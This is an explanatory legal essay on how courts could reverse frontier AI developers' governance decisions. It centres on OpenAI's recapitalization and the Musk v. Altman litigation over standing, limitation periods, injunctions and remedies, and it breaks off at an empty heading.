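# Legal Remedies for Reversing a Frontier AI Developer's Governance Decisions

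## What a court would be asked to undo

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best-known American-owned ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Each decides who controls it, what purpose it serves and which safety limits it accepts. These governance decisions concern more people than most companies' internal affairs do, because some of the developers describe the technology as dangerous. In its stock-market filing of October 2026, Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Lichtenberg reported in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026).

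People who think a developer's governance decision broke the law can go to court. A judge who agrees must decide how to remedy a decision the company may have carried out months or years earlier. Most of the relevant law comes from Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, and California, where both are based. Federal competition and consumer protection law is also relevant.

### Five kinds of decision

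A developer can change its corporate form. OpenAI did this on 28 October 2025, when it completed what it calls its recapitalization. Its for-profit arm, which had limited investors' returns, became a public benefit corporation with conventional shares. The chair of OpenAI's board announced the change in *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025). *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit by OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk, also concerns the company's move away from its nonprofit beginnings.

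Mergers and asset sales can put a developer under new control without changing its stated purpose. Musk's AI company, xAI, merged with his rocket company, SpaceX, shortly before SpaceX sold shares to the public in June 2026. The offering raised $75 billion (Ruwitch, 2026, *SpaceX blasts off with a record-breaking $75 billion IPO*).

Choosing leaders is also a governance decision. In a famous case from November 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit removed Sam Altman as chief executive and director, and Greg Brockman as a director. According to OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general, virtually all employees backed the two men, Altman regained both posts and Brockman became president. No court was involved. The reversal was also incomplete because the board changed, with OpenAI adding five new independent directors in the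 following months.

Developers also drop safety commitments. In February 2025 Google deleted from its published AI principles a pledge not to build AI for weapons or for certain kinds of surveillance. OpenAI's Charter, a statement of principles, promises that if a safety-conscious project with compatible values comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter from legal experts, nonprofit representatives and former OpenAI employees, listed this "stop-and-assist" clause among the safeguards whose future under OpenAI's restructuring plans was unknown. Whether a court would enforce the clause has not been tested.

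Releasing a model is a matter of governance because somebody inside the company has the authority to refuse it, though training or releasing one looks more like a product decision. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020 after using over 17,000 times the computing power that GPT-1 had needed two years before, and by May 2025 more than 500 million people were using ChatGPT. A committee of OpenAI's nonprofit board can halt a release. The timing of a refusal matters because nobody can recall a model once outsiders have copied it.

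### Whom the directors answer to

Directors owe fiduciary duties, which are legal obligations to act loyally and carefully on behalf of someone else. The corporate form determines who that is.

In an ordinary company, the directors owe their duties to the corporation and its stockholders. They may treat workers, customers or the public well, but in Delaware they must be able to connect this to the stockholders' long-run interest. Stockholders elect the board and can sue if the directors breach their duties.

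A nonprofit has no stockholders. Its directors owe their duties to the organisation, its charitable mission and the public that the mission serves. Such a large group cannot easily hire a lawyer, so under Delaware law the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity".

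A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company with an additional purpose written into its charter. Its directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the stated public benefit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its sale of shares, describes the company's public benefit as the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term good.

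On paper, the public benefit corporation sits halfway between the other two forms, but in enforcement it is much closer to the ordinary company. The letter *Not for Private Gain* argued that its directors owe the public no duty that the public, or an official on its behalf, can enforce. Only stockholders can sue over how directors balance profit against the public benefit, and they have financial reasons to prefer profit. OpenAI gave up the plan the letter opposed a month later, so the nonprofit did not lose control as the letter had predicted. OpenAI answered that, in its own case, the nonprofit's continuing control would keep the new corporation faithful to its mission. The letter's argument about the form is still relevant to Anthropic, which has no nonprofit above it.

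### OpenAI before and after the recapitalization

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and raised $130.5 million from donors. By 2018 its board had concluded that donations would never pay for the computing power it needed, so in 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary, controlled by the nonprofit, that could take investors' money. Investors' returns were capped, and everything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. According to OpenAI's letter to California, the nonprofit transferred assets to the subsidiary in return for a stake that an independent valuation found to be of equal market value. Investors also received notice that the duty to the mission came before any obligation to make a profit.

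Microsoft became the most important of them. It invested more than $13 billion and reportedly had a claim to roughly 49 percent of the profits, according to The Decoder. *Not for Private Gain* says Microsoft's contract gave it no right to AGI technology.

OpenAI's first plan to replace this arrangement went much further than the one it carried out. A public benefit corporation would have run the business, while the nonprofit held shares in it and paid for charitable work in fields such as health care and education. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review on 9 October 2024 and worked with her California counterpart, Rob Bonta. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. Both attorneys general allowed the revised plan to proceed, with conditions.

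The nonprofit now has the name OpenAI Foundation, and the business is OpenAI Group PBC. OpenAI's *Our structure* gives the division of ownership at closing:

- the Foundation held 26 percent, worth about $130 billion;
- Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, which Fortune (2025) valued at around $135 billion;
- current and former employees and investors held the remaining 47 percent.

The Foundation also received a warrant, a contractual right to more shares if the Group's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. At the end of 2025, the Foundation held about $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in share rights, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Microsoft gave up its exclusive rights as OpenAI's cloud provider but kept access to OpenAI's technology through 2032, which now includes AGI models.

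Control of the Group does not depend on these percentages. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI describes Class N stock, a special class through which the Foundation alone appoints the Group's directors and can remove them. The Group also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell material assets or, with narrow exceptions, issue stock that carries a vote on directors. On safety and security questions, the Group's directors may consider only the mission, without the usual balancing against other interests. The Foundation's board decides whether to give up the Class N stock.

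The practical strength of this control is open to dispute. At closing, every Foundation director also sat on the Group's board except Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee. A second director was to leave the Group's board within a year. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the control "is illusory", because there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the for-profit.

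A plaintiff who asks a court to restore the nonprofit's control would be asking for something that OpenAI says the nonprofit never gave up. The nonprofit clearly did give up its claim to all profits above the caps. The newsletter Obsolete reported at the time that regulators had allowed OpenAI to abolish those caps. To restore them, a judge would have to take the right to unlimited gains away from investors and employees who now hold ordinary shares.

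### Control at the other developers

Anthropic divides control between the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company, and its seven co-founders. The trust holds a single share that generally lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. The co-founders own another single share, through a company of their own, with 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters. Lichtenberg notes that the founders' share disappears once fewer than three of them have remained in that company for 90 days, whereas the trust's share has no expiry date. The founders may also be able to overrule the trust if the employees side with them, according to Mowshowitz's reading in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026).

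Google DeepMind is a subsidiary of Alphabet, so Alphabet's board makes the decisions that matter most. Shares with extra votes have long given Larry Page and Sergey Brin voting control of Alphabet, and similar shares have given Mark Zuckerberg voting control of Meta. xAI now belongs to SpaceX, a Texas corporation with Musk as its chief executive (SpaceX, *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026).

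As of December 2026, OpenAI is the only one of the five that is not publicly traded, either directly or through a parent. Alphabet and Meta have been listed for years, SpaceX listed in June 2026, and Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Altman said in September that OpenAI's offering had slipped to 2027 (Garfinkle, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, 2026). The latest reported date is the first half of that year (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*, 2026).

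Some orders are harder to grant once a developer is listed on a stock exchange. Its shares change hands every trading day, so a judge who cancels a stock issue may be taking property from buyers who had no part in the decision and no reason to suspect anything was wrong with it.

### From liability to remedy

Courts decide liability (whether the defendant broke the law) separately from remedy (what to do about it), so a plaintiff can win on the first and lose on the second. In 2001 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., agreed that Microsoft had unlawfully protected its Windows monopoly, but in the same judgment it threw out the trial judge's order to break the company in two. OpenAI contested both liability and remedy in its letter to California. It denied that it had breached any charitable trust (property that the holder must use for a stated charitable purpose) and disputed that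 "sweeping relief" would be the right response to any violation.

The usual remedy in a civil case is damages, a sum of money to make up for the plaintiff's loss. Damages suit governance disputes badly because if a developer abandons a promise to humanity, no one person has a measurable financial loss, and the company can pay damages and carry on as before. Plaintiffs therefore ask for equitable relief, which is a court order to do something, stop doing it or reverse it. They have no automatic right to such an order. They normally have to show why money would not be enough, and the judge weighs the hardship to each side and the public interest.

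| What the order acts on | Remedy | What the court orders |
|---|---|---|
| The transaction | Preliminary injunction | Hold matters still until trial |
| The transaction | Rescission | Cancel the deal and return each side to its earlier position |
| The transaction | Divestiture | Sell or separate a business or asset |
| The money | Disgorgement | Give up gains obtained through wrongdoing |
| The model | Model deletion | Destroy a trained model |
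| The people | Removal | Take a director or executive out of office |
| Future conduct | Structural injunction | Change how the organisation runs, under the court's supervision |

"Undo" has at least three meanings when applied to these remedies, and the recapitalization shows how much they differ.

Reversal can mean restoring the earlier position. The profit caps would return, the Foundation would regain its claim to everything above them, and Microsoft would exchange its 27 percent stake for something like its former share of the profits. The court would also have to decide how to treat anyone who had bought or sold shares in the meantime.

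Undoing a decision can also mean removing its benefit. The court would leave the new structure in place and take the gains from those who profited, for instance by transferring shares from investors to the Foundation. This would avoid rebuilding a company that no longer exists, but it would require calculating how much of the gain came from the wrong and how much from several years of selling a popular product.

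Undoing a decision can also mean preventing its further effects. The court then leaves the structure and the past gains alone and limits what the company may do from now on, for example by forbidding the Foundation to give up its Class N stock without the court's permission.

An order can succeed in one of these senses and fail in another. If a developer trains a model in breach of a binding commitment, disgorgement could take all the money the model has earned but leave the model running. Deleting the model would stop the developer from using it again, but the developer would keep the earnings, and anyone else who already had a copy would still have it.

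## Who may sue, and by when

A court can reverse a governance decision only if someone with standing, the legal right to bring a particular claim, asks it to before the statute of limitations runs out. *Musk v. Altman* had problems with both standing and timing, and failed because it was filed too late.

The choice of plaintiff also limits the available remedies. A donor and an attorney general can challenge the same transaction but be entitled to seek very different orders.

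| Plaintiff | Possible claims | Remedies within reach | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| State attorney general | Misuse of charitable assets, or breach of duty by a charity's directors | Injunction, return of property, removal of directors, reversal of a transaction | Ten years in California |
| Director of the charity | The same | The same | Probably three years, as for donors |
| Members of the charity | The same, partly in the charity's name | The same, but removal requires a minimum number of members | Probably three years, as for donors |
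| Donor | Breach of the trust that the gift created, or unjust enrichment | Injunction, correction of the breach, return of gains; removal is doubtful | Three years for breach of trust and two for unjust enrichment, usually from discovery |
| Shareholder | Failure to balance profit against the public benefit, or disloyalty by directors | Injunction, rescission, money paid to the company | About three years in Delaware |
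| Competitor | Harm to competition, or false advertising | Injunction, divestiture, damages | Four years for antitrust damages |
| Federal agency | Harm to competition, or deception of consumers | Injunction, divestiture, model deletion | No fixed deadline for an order undoing a merger |

Competitors and federal agencies have powerful remedies, but their claims concern markets and consumers. Musk's company xAI joined his lawsuit as a competitor and alleged in the *Second Amended Complaint* (Musk, 2025) that OpenAI and Microsoft had made investors promise not to fund rivals. xAI could have won that claim without changing who controls OpenAI or what purpose it serves.

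### Enforcing a charity's purpose

California's main rule is section 5142 of its Corporations Code. According to FindLaw's *California Code, Corporations Code*, these people may sue over a breach of charitable trust:

- the charity itself, or a member suing in its name;
- an officer of the charity;
- a director of the charity;
- a person with a "reversionary, contractual, or property interest" in the trust's assets (a reversionary interest means that the property goes back to that person if the charity breaks the terms);
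- the attorney general, or a "relator", a private person whom the attorney general authorises to sue.

They may ask the court to "enjoin, correct, obtain damages for or to otherwise remedy" the breach. The attorney general must receive notice of any private suit and may join it.

Section 5142 also protects the charity's business partners. A court may cancel a contract, or forbid anyone to perform it, only if every party to the contract is also a party to the lawsuit, none of them gave value in good faith without actually knowing about the trust restriction, and doing so is fair. A plaintiff who wants to undo an investment therefore has to sue the investors as well as the developer.

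Removing a director is harder. Public.Law's *Corporations Code section 5223* lets another director, the attorney general or a group of members sue for removal, but it does not list donors. The group must have 20 members or twice a number set elsewhere in the code, whichever is less. The plaintiff must prove fraud, dishonesty, gross abuse of authority or a breach of certain duties.

Directors are therefore the strongest private plaintiffs, but their colleagues may vote them out. The California Supreme Court held in 2023 that a director who loses the seat after suing may continue the case, according to Justia's *Turner v. Victoria*. The ruling does not help someone who leaves the board before suing.

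OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, and courts normally apply the law of the state of incorporation to a company's internal affairs. In *Musk v. Altman*, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers nevertheless applied California's section 5142 because OpenAI had built up its charitable assets, had its main office and had allegedly breached its duties in that state. Removing a director is much closer to an internal affair than transferring property is, so her reasoning may not extend to section 5223.

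California's attorney general has more time to sue than anyone else. Public.Law's *Government Code section 12596* allows ten years from the date the claim arose, including for claims against people who helped with certain breaches. OpenAI moved substantially all of its intellectual property and its employees out of the nonprofit after announcing its for-profit subsidiary in March 2019, so the deadline for California to sue over that transfer is about 2029.

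### Enforcing a public benefit corporation's purpose

Section 367 of Delaware's corporation law requires plaintiffs who sue to enforce the directors' duty to balance profit against the public benefit to own, individually or together, at least 2 percent of the outstanding shares on the day they sue. FindLaw's *Delaware Code Title 8. Corporations § 367* gives the minimum for companies listed on a national exchange as 2 percent or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less.

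The difference is very large for a frontier AI developer. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) gives OpenAI's valuation as $852 billion, at which 2 percent of the company was worth about $17 billion. Since Anthropic listed, its shareholders have needed shares worth only $2 million between them, and OpenAI's threshold will fall to the same figure if it lists. Listing can make an order harder to grant, as the earlier example of cancelled shares showed, but it makes this claim much easier to bring.

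New shareholders usually cannot challenge old decisions through a derivative claim, which a shareholder brings on the company's behalf. Section 327 of Delaware's General Corporation Law generally requires the plaintiff to have owned shares at the time of the disputed transaction. Somebody who bought Anthropic shares on the first day of trading could challenge a later weakening of its safety commitments but probably not an earlier one.

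The 2 percent rule covers only the balancing duty. A shareholder who accuses directors of disloyalty, such as selling company property to themselves too cheaply, does not have to meet it.

### Musk as a donor

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020. He left its board in February 2018 and sued in August 2024, so he no longer had a director's right to sue and had to sue as a donor.

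California courts have become more willing to let donors sue. Before 1964, only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust. That year, in *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons*, the state's supreme court let people with a "sufficient special interest" in a trust, such as its trustees, sue as well. In 2005, an appeals court let a foundation sue UCLA over a professorship in heart and chest surgery. The foundation had paid for the post and said UCLA had failed to appoint a qualified person.

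The *Restatement of Trusts*, an influential summary of the law, also changed its position. Its second edition said that a settlor, the person who creates a trust, could not sue to enforce a charitable trust, but its third edition said the settlor could. Gonzalez Rogers followed the third edition in her *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (FindLaw, 2026).

OpenAI also objected that Musk had given through intermediaries. Much of his money had passed through donor-advised funds, which legally own what donors contribute and let them only advise on where it goes. OpenAI argued that Musk therefore no longer had any interest in the money. The judge disagreed, partly because such a rule would make many charitable trusts harder to enforce.

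Musk still had to show that a trust existed. A gift to a charity can create one if it is for a specific purpose, but not if it is for the charity's general purposes. Geeta Kohli Tewari, a business law professor at Delaware Law School, told Fortune in 2025 that a donor without a binding contract cannot control a nonprofit's choice to become a for-profit. Musk said he had given on the conditions that OpenAI stay a nonprofit and make its technology open source. OpenAI denied that he had attached any conditions, and the judge thought the evidence was disputed enough to need a trial.

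### Claiming for someone else

Musk's complaint of November 2024 contained 26 claims. Three were derivative, so any recovery would have gone to OpenAI's nonprofit. Gonzalez Rogers dismissed these because Musk had no standing to seek remedies on the nonprofit's behalf. She divided most of the rest into two phases, with Musk's claims as a donor first and the competition claims later.

The dismissal left Musk seeking a remedy that did not fit his grievance. He complained that insiders had taken a charity's assets for private gain, and the natural remedy would have been to return those assets to the charity. In January 2026 he instead told the court that he wanted more than $100 billion for himself, most of which would have come from the nonprofit. His own expert witness agreed that part of the nonprofit's economic interest would transfer to Musk.

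In April he reversed this and said all the money should go to the nonprofit. OpenAI (2026) replied that he was now bringing the kind of derivative claim the judge had already dismissed.

OpenAI's objection was serious but probably went too far. In the UCLA case, the disputed gift would have passed to another medical school, so the donor was not asking for its money back either. Section 5142 also lets a qualified plaintiff "correct" a breach of trust, which often means returning property to the charity. The objection was weakest for property bought with Musk's own gifts and much stronger for everything that investors, employees and executives had gained from the business since 2019.

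Plaintiffs seeking the return of an organisation's property can check before they file whether the law allows them to sue on its behalf. If it does not, they may lose the remedy even if they prove the wrong.

### Asking for a remedy too late

In his January notice, Musk described one remedy in detail, the payment to himself. He also said he planned to seek an injunction and other "appropriate equitable relief", but did not explain what those orders would be. According to OpenAI, his lawyers refused to specify them when asked. At a conference on 13 March, the judge asked whether Musk wanted the same remedy on all four claims then set for trial, and his lawyer said yes.

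On 7 April, less than three weeks before trial, Musk (2026), in *Plaintiff's Amended Notice of Remedies*, asked for five orders:

1. A permanent injunction would hold the nonprofit and its for-profit companies to safety-first development, open research and broad public benefit. The court would keep authority over any product release, fundraising or corporate deal that affected those commitments.
2. Altman would lose his seat on the nonprofit's board, and both he and Brockman would lose their positions as officers of the for-profit.
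3. The two men would hand over to the charity their equity and any other personal benefits from the for-profit business.
4. Everyone else who had gained improperly from the conversion, including Microsoft, would also give those gains to the charity.
5. The court would unwind the conversion and restore OpenAI as a genuine public charity. Musk called this the most fundamental of his requests.

The package would have limited OpenAI's future conduct, taken back past gains and restored its earlier structure. OpenAI objected to all of it as an "ambush". Musk had not put the injunction or the removals in his complaint, and the period for gathering evidence had closed. His only financial expert had analysed the gains of just one OpenAI defendant, the nonprofit, so Musk had no figures for what Altman, Brockman or OpenAI's employees should repay.

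OpenAI also argued against the individual orders. On removal, it pointed out that Musk was neither a director nor a member, and that California's attorney general had brought both of the cases he cited. It argued that the continuing injunction would have a federal judge supervise the company's business decisions indefinitely and displace the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who already supervise the nonprofit.

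Its reply on unwinding relied mainly on Musk's conduct. In 2024 Musk had argued that the court should block an early version of the recapitalization because the two attorneys general had not approved it. They approved the final version after more than a year of review and several changes. Musk did not try to stop that version when OpenAI disclosed it in September 2025, and he did not amend his complaint after the recapitalization closed. His expert on nonprofits testified that his concern was with earlier restructurings. In March 2026 one of Musk's lawyers told the judge that the role of the attorneys general had "nothing to do with the issues in the case".

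The recapitalization may still have been unlawful, but these points show how hard it would have been to unwind in a case that both sides had spent a year preparing as a dispute about earlier events and a payment to Musk.

Gonzalez Rogers postponed the issue of the late notice. Daily Journal's *Judge closes Musk-OpenAI hearing, signals possible split trial ahead* (2026) reports that she held a hearing on 13 April, closed it to the public without giving a reason, and afterwards indicated that she might split the trial. Neither side objected. Four days later she ordered a first phase on liability and, if necessary, a second on remedies. No known ruling struck out or allowed the five requests.

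The second phase began on 18 May, when the judge heard arguments on remedies while the jury deliberated. It had barely started when she announced at 10:23 that morning that there was a verdict, according to WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. The hearing produced no decision on any of the five orders.

A plaintiff who wants structural relief should name it in the complaint and gather evidence for it from the start. If the plaintiff only promises to seek "appropriate" relief later, the defendant can easily object and the judge has little basis for ordering structural relief.

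### When the clock starts on a gradual change

Three days before the trial began, the judge let Musk drop his two fraud claims. That left the jury with two of his original 26 claims, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment (Mekelburg and Burnson, 2026, *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial*). Musk was seeking as much as $134 billion.

Musk had sued in August 2024, so the three-year limit reached back to August 2021 and the two-year limit to August 2022. California's discovery rule can extend these periods. Under this rule, the clock starts only when the plaintiff discovers the wrong or has reason to discover it. The dispute was therefore about what Musk knew and when:

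- In 2017, by his own later testimony, he began to suspect that he was being "swindled".
- In August 2018 Altman sent him a draft term sheet for the for-profit subsidiary.
- In March 2019 OpenAI publicly announced the subsidiary.
- In July 2019 Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in it.
- In September 2020 Musk made his last payment to OpenAI. In the same month he wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft".
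- In January 2023 Microsoft agreed to invest another $10 billion.

Musk argued that OpenAI had changed gradually and had hidden the extent of the change. Altman told him in March 2019 that investors understood they "should never expect a profit". But the cap on their profits was above $250 billion, and there was no evidence that Altman had told him the details of the cap or the asset transfer. Musk said the breach became clear only with the $10 billion deal. In January 2026, Gonzalez Rogers found his argument plausible enough to leave to a jury.

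The jury did not accept it. The trial began on 27 April and lasted three weeks. The nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that both claims were filed too late. Their verdict was advisory, so the judge could have decided differently, but she adopted it immediately and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding, and Law360 reported that she would issue a short written ruling.

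Gradual changes force plaintiffs to choose between suing before there is clear harm and waiting at the risk of missing the deadline. If the limitations period had started with the March 2019 announcement, Musk would have had to sue by March 2022, eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. OpenAI could then have said that the nonprofit was still in control, that investors' returns were capped and that nobody had lost anything. By the time the change had become dramatic, the deadline for challenging its first step would have passed.

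A plaintiff might respond by challenging only the latest step, the recapitalization that closed in October 2025. A three-year limitations period that began then would run until October 2028. The plaintiff would have to show that the recapitalization did some new harm, for instance by abolishing the profit caps, and did not merely complete a change that began in 2019. Musk did not argue his case this way. A complaint that relies mainly on evidence from the first year of a long transition risks being time-barred, even if it also covers recent events.

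### What the court never decided

The jurors stopped at the first question on their verdict form, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). They did not decide whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust, whether OpenAI, Altman and Brockman had broken it, or whether Microsoft had knowingly helped. They also did not reach OpenAI's defence of unclean hands, which bars a plaintiff who has behaved badly in the same matter. OpenAI had accused Musk of trying to hire away its employees for a rival business.

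Safety barely came up at trial, and Gonzalez Rogers repeatedly stopped both sides from presenting evidence about it. The case therefore did not resolve whether a donor, or anyone else, can enforce a developer's safety commitments. It also did not decide whether a judge may unwind a restructuring that two attorneys general have approved.

Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. No ruling from that court is known as of December 2026. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the judge suggested an appeal would be difficult because the timing was a question of fact. Appeals courts review legal errors freely but defer to trial courts on facts. Musk's best chance is probably to argue that the court applied the wrong legal test for when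 the time limit for suing began to run. Even if he wins the appeal, he will likely have to go through another trial on liability well before he gets any of the five orders he seeks.

### Whether attorneys general should decide alone

*Musk v. Altman* gives some support to the view that private plaintiffs should stay out of these disputes. Musk owned a direct competitor, and OpenAI had rejected his $97.4 billion bid for the nonprofit's assets in February 2025. The judge called the trial "a gigantic irony" because Musk was building his own for-profit AI company. An attorney general has no competing product, can seek every remedy Musk sought, and in California has ten years to sue. Two attorney general offices had also spent over a year negotiating the terms of the recapitalization, with much better access to the company than a donor could expect.

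The argument for wider standing is that attorneys general cannot or will not police every charity. When the California Supreme Court widened standing in 1964, it relied on the practical difficulties of leaving enforcement to one official and saw no policy against "supplementing the Attorney General's power". It worried about harassing lawsuits, but mainly from the general public.

The evidence is mixed on whether the attorneys general lacked the will to act against OpenAI. Bonta asked the court to dismiss him from Musk's suit, according to MLex's *California AG Bonta asks to be dismissed from Musk-OpenAI US lawsuit* (2025). He argued that the Constitution limits suits against states in federal court and that the suit made no valid claim against him. He and Jennings later won concessions from OpenAI outside court. California also sued OpenAI in November 2026, over its safeguards rather than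 its corporate structure.

The approval itself is a bigger problem, because to reverse the recapitalization, either office would have to challenge a transaction it had allowed. If nobody else could sue, a mistake in that review would be almost impossible to correct until a successor took a different view.

Private enforcement also has a poor record. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* argues that the case shows how hard it is to rely on individuals to enforce a nonprofit's obligations. That is fair, but many of the difficulties came from Musk himself, who waited to sue, changed the remedy he sought and had a business interest in the outcome.

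Section 5142 is a reasonable compromise. It lets a limited group of private people sue but gives the attorney general notice and a chance to join. Relator status, which lets a private person take on the case with the attorney general's permission, can also help when the office lacks money or staff. It doesn't help when the office is unwilling to act, because the office can refuse permission.

A nonprofit's directors would be better placed to sue than any donor. They see decisions before the public does, can seek to remove colleagues, and can continue a suit after losing their seats. At OpenAI, however, such a suit is unlikely as long as the two boards largely overlap.

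## Freezing the decision before it takes effect

Stopping a governance decision is simpler than reversing it. Until a deal closes and the parties exchange the money, shares and property, a judge can order them to wait. After closing, the judge also has to consider investors who have paid and employees who have moved.

A temporary restraining order is the quickest option. A federal judge can grant one within hours and, in an emergency, without hearing the other side. An order granted that way lasts 14 days, and the judge can normally extend it only once without the other side's consent. The order gives the court time to consider a preliminary injunction, which lasts until trial.

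Delaware's Court of Chancery, a specialist business court, also issues status quo orders, mostly when two groups both claim to be a company's rightful directors. Under such an order, the company may carry on its ordinary business but cannot sell major assets or issue new shares until the court decides who is in charge. If anyone had gone to court over Sam Altman's removal in November 2023, an order like this could have kept ChatGPT running while preventing either side from selling the business.

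An expedited trial leads to a final ruling sooner, but the defendant can still close the deal the day before trial unless a judge forbids it or the defendant has promised to wait.

### What the plaintiff must prove

The US Supreme Court set the federal test for a preliminary injunction in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008). Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers applied it to OpenAI in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025). The plaintiff must show four things:

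1. The plaintiff is likely to win the case.
2. Without the order, the plaintiff is likely to suffer irreparable harm, which is harm that money could not make good later.
3. The balance of hardships favours the plaintiff.
4. The order is in the public interest.

In the Ninth Circuit, a plaintiff who raises only "serious questions" about the merits can still get an injunction if the hardships tip sharply in the plaintiff's favour and the other two parts of the test are met. Delaware's test is similar.

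Irreparable harm is often easier to show than likelihood of success in a dispute about a charity's purpose, because damages are a poor remedy there. A shareholder who complains of a bad price has more trouble showing irreparable harm, since damages would cover the loss. Likelihood of success is hard for almost everyone to show, because the plaintiff has to do it near the start of the case, usually before seeing the company's internal documents.

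### The bond

A plaintiff who gets an injunction normally has to post a bond. Rule 65(c) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires security to cover the costs and damages of a defendant who is later found to have been wrongly restrained. The judge sets the amount, which usually caps what the defendant can recover.

Suppose a developer earns $3 billion a month and a judge forbids it to release a new model for the 12 months until trial. If the order cuts its revenue by only 5 percent, the company loses $1.8 billion, about 47 times what Elon Musk gave OpenAI. For a bond of that size, a surety, a company that guarantees the bond for a fee, might charge 1 percent a year, or $18 million, and would probably also want collateral. A plaintiff who lost at trial could owe the full $1.8 billion. Musk could take that risk, but a group of former employees or a small charity could not.

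Courts in the Ninth Circuit have sometimes required only a token bond, or none, from plaintiffs suing in the public interest. The federal government never has to post a bond, and California does not have to in its own courts, which is another advantage of having an attorney general as the plaintiff.

Private plaintiffs can also keep the bond low by asking for a narrower order. An order barring the OpenAI Foundation from giving up its Class N stock, the shares through which it appoints the business's directors, would cost OpenAI almost nothing while it lasted.

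### Musk's attempt to stop OpenAI's conversion

Musk asked for a great deal more than that. In a motion dated 29 November 2024, his lawyer, Toberoff (2024), argued that the plaintiffs were likely to win or had at least raised serious questions. They wanted the court to stop OpenAI and the other defendants from:

- making or enforcing agreements with investors not to fund OpenAI's competitors;
- sharing directors or sensitive information between OpenAI and Microsoft;
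- taking any step towards converting OpenAI to a for-profit, or transferring its material assets;
- having OpenAI do business with any entity in which a defendant had a material financial interest.

Each request covered any action "tending to have the effect of" the result it sought to prevent. At a three-hour hearing on 4 February 2025, Gonzalez Rogers criticised the filings as vague and broad, according to Law360's *OpenAI Judge Rips Musk's 'Broad' Bid To Block For-Profit* (2025). She refused all four requests a month later.

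Three of the claims failed easily. To show that OpenAI had told investors not to fund rivals, xAI relied mainly on three newspaper articles and had no statement from any investor. xAI had also raised over $11 billion, which made irreparable harm hard to believe. The two people accused of linking the OpenAI and Microsoft boards had both left OpenAI's board before the plaintiffs brought that claim. Neither Musk nor his co-plaintiff Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI employee, belonged to any of the groups that California law allows to sue over self-dealing.

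The third request, to stop the conversion, came closest to succeeding. The judge decided that Musk had standing for the purposes of the motion, but Musk also had to show that his donations had probably created a charitable trust. No contract or gift agreement set conditions on the donations, and his only evidence was emails and later social media posts.

In a September 2017 email, Musk told Altman that he would stop funding OpenAI until it firmly committed to remaining a nonprofit, and Altman replied that he was still "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" The judge therefore rejected OpenAI's argument that there was no evidence of any promise. But OpenAI had evidence that Musk had himself considered making it a for-profit. The judge called his chances on this question a "toss-up", which was not enough for an injunction.

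She said the other three parts of the test depended on whether a trust existed. If one did, an injunction would be in the public interest and the hardships "would certainly tip" towards the plaintiffs, because Altman and Greg Brockman had promised not to use OpenAI to enrich themselves. She also agreed that using the public's money to fund a nonprofit's conversion causes irreparable harm. But Musk had weakened his case on harm by bidding for OpenAI's assets the week after the hearing.

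In the order, Gonzalez Rogers quoted the Ninth Circuit's easier test but did not explain why a toss-up was not a "serious question". She may have thought the hardships could not tip sharply towards Musk while it was unclear whether a trust existed. A plaintiff with similar evidence should argue the easier test separately and in detail.

The judge offered Musk a fast trial instead. The full case, with its 26 claims, was unlikely to be ready until 2027 or 2028, and an unlawful conversion could do a lot of harm in the meantime. She was prepared to try the trust claim, and perhaps the related contract claims, in the autumn of 2025 if the parties put everything else on hold.

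OpenAI closed its recapitalization in October 2025, six months before Musk's lawsuit against it went to trial. Musk lost because he had sued too late.

### A defeat or a warning

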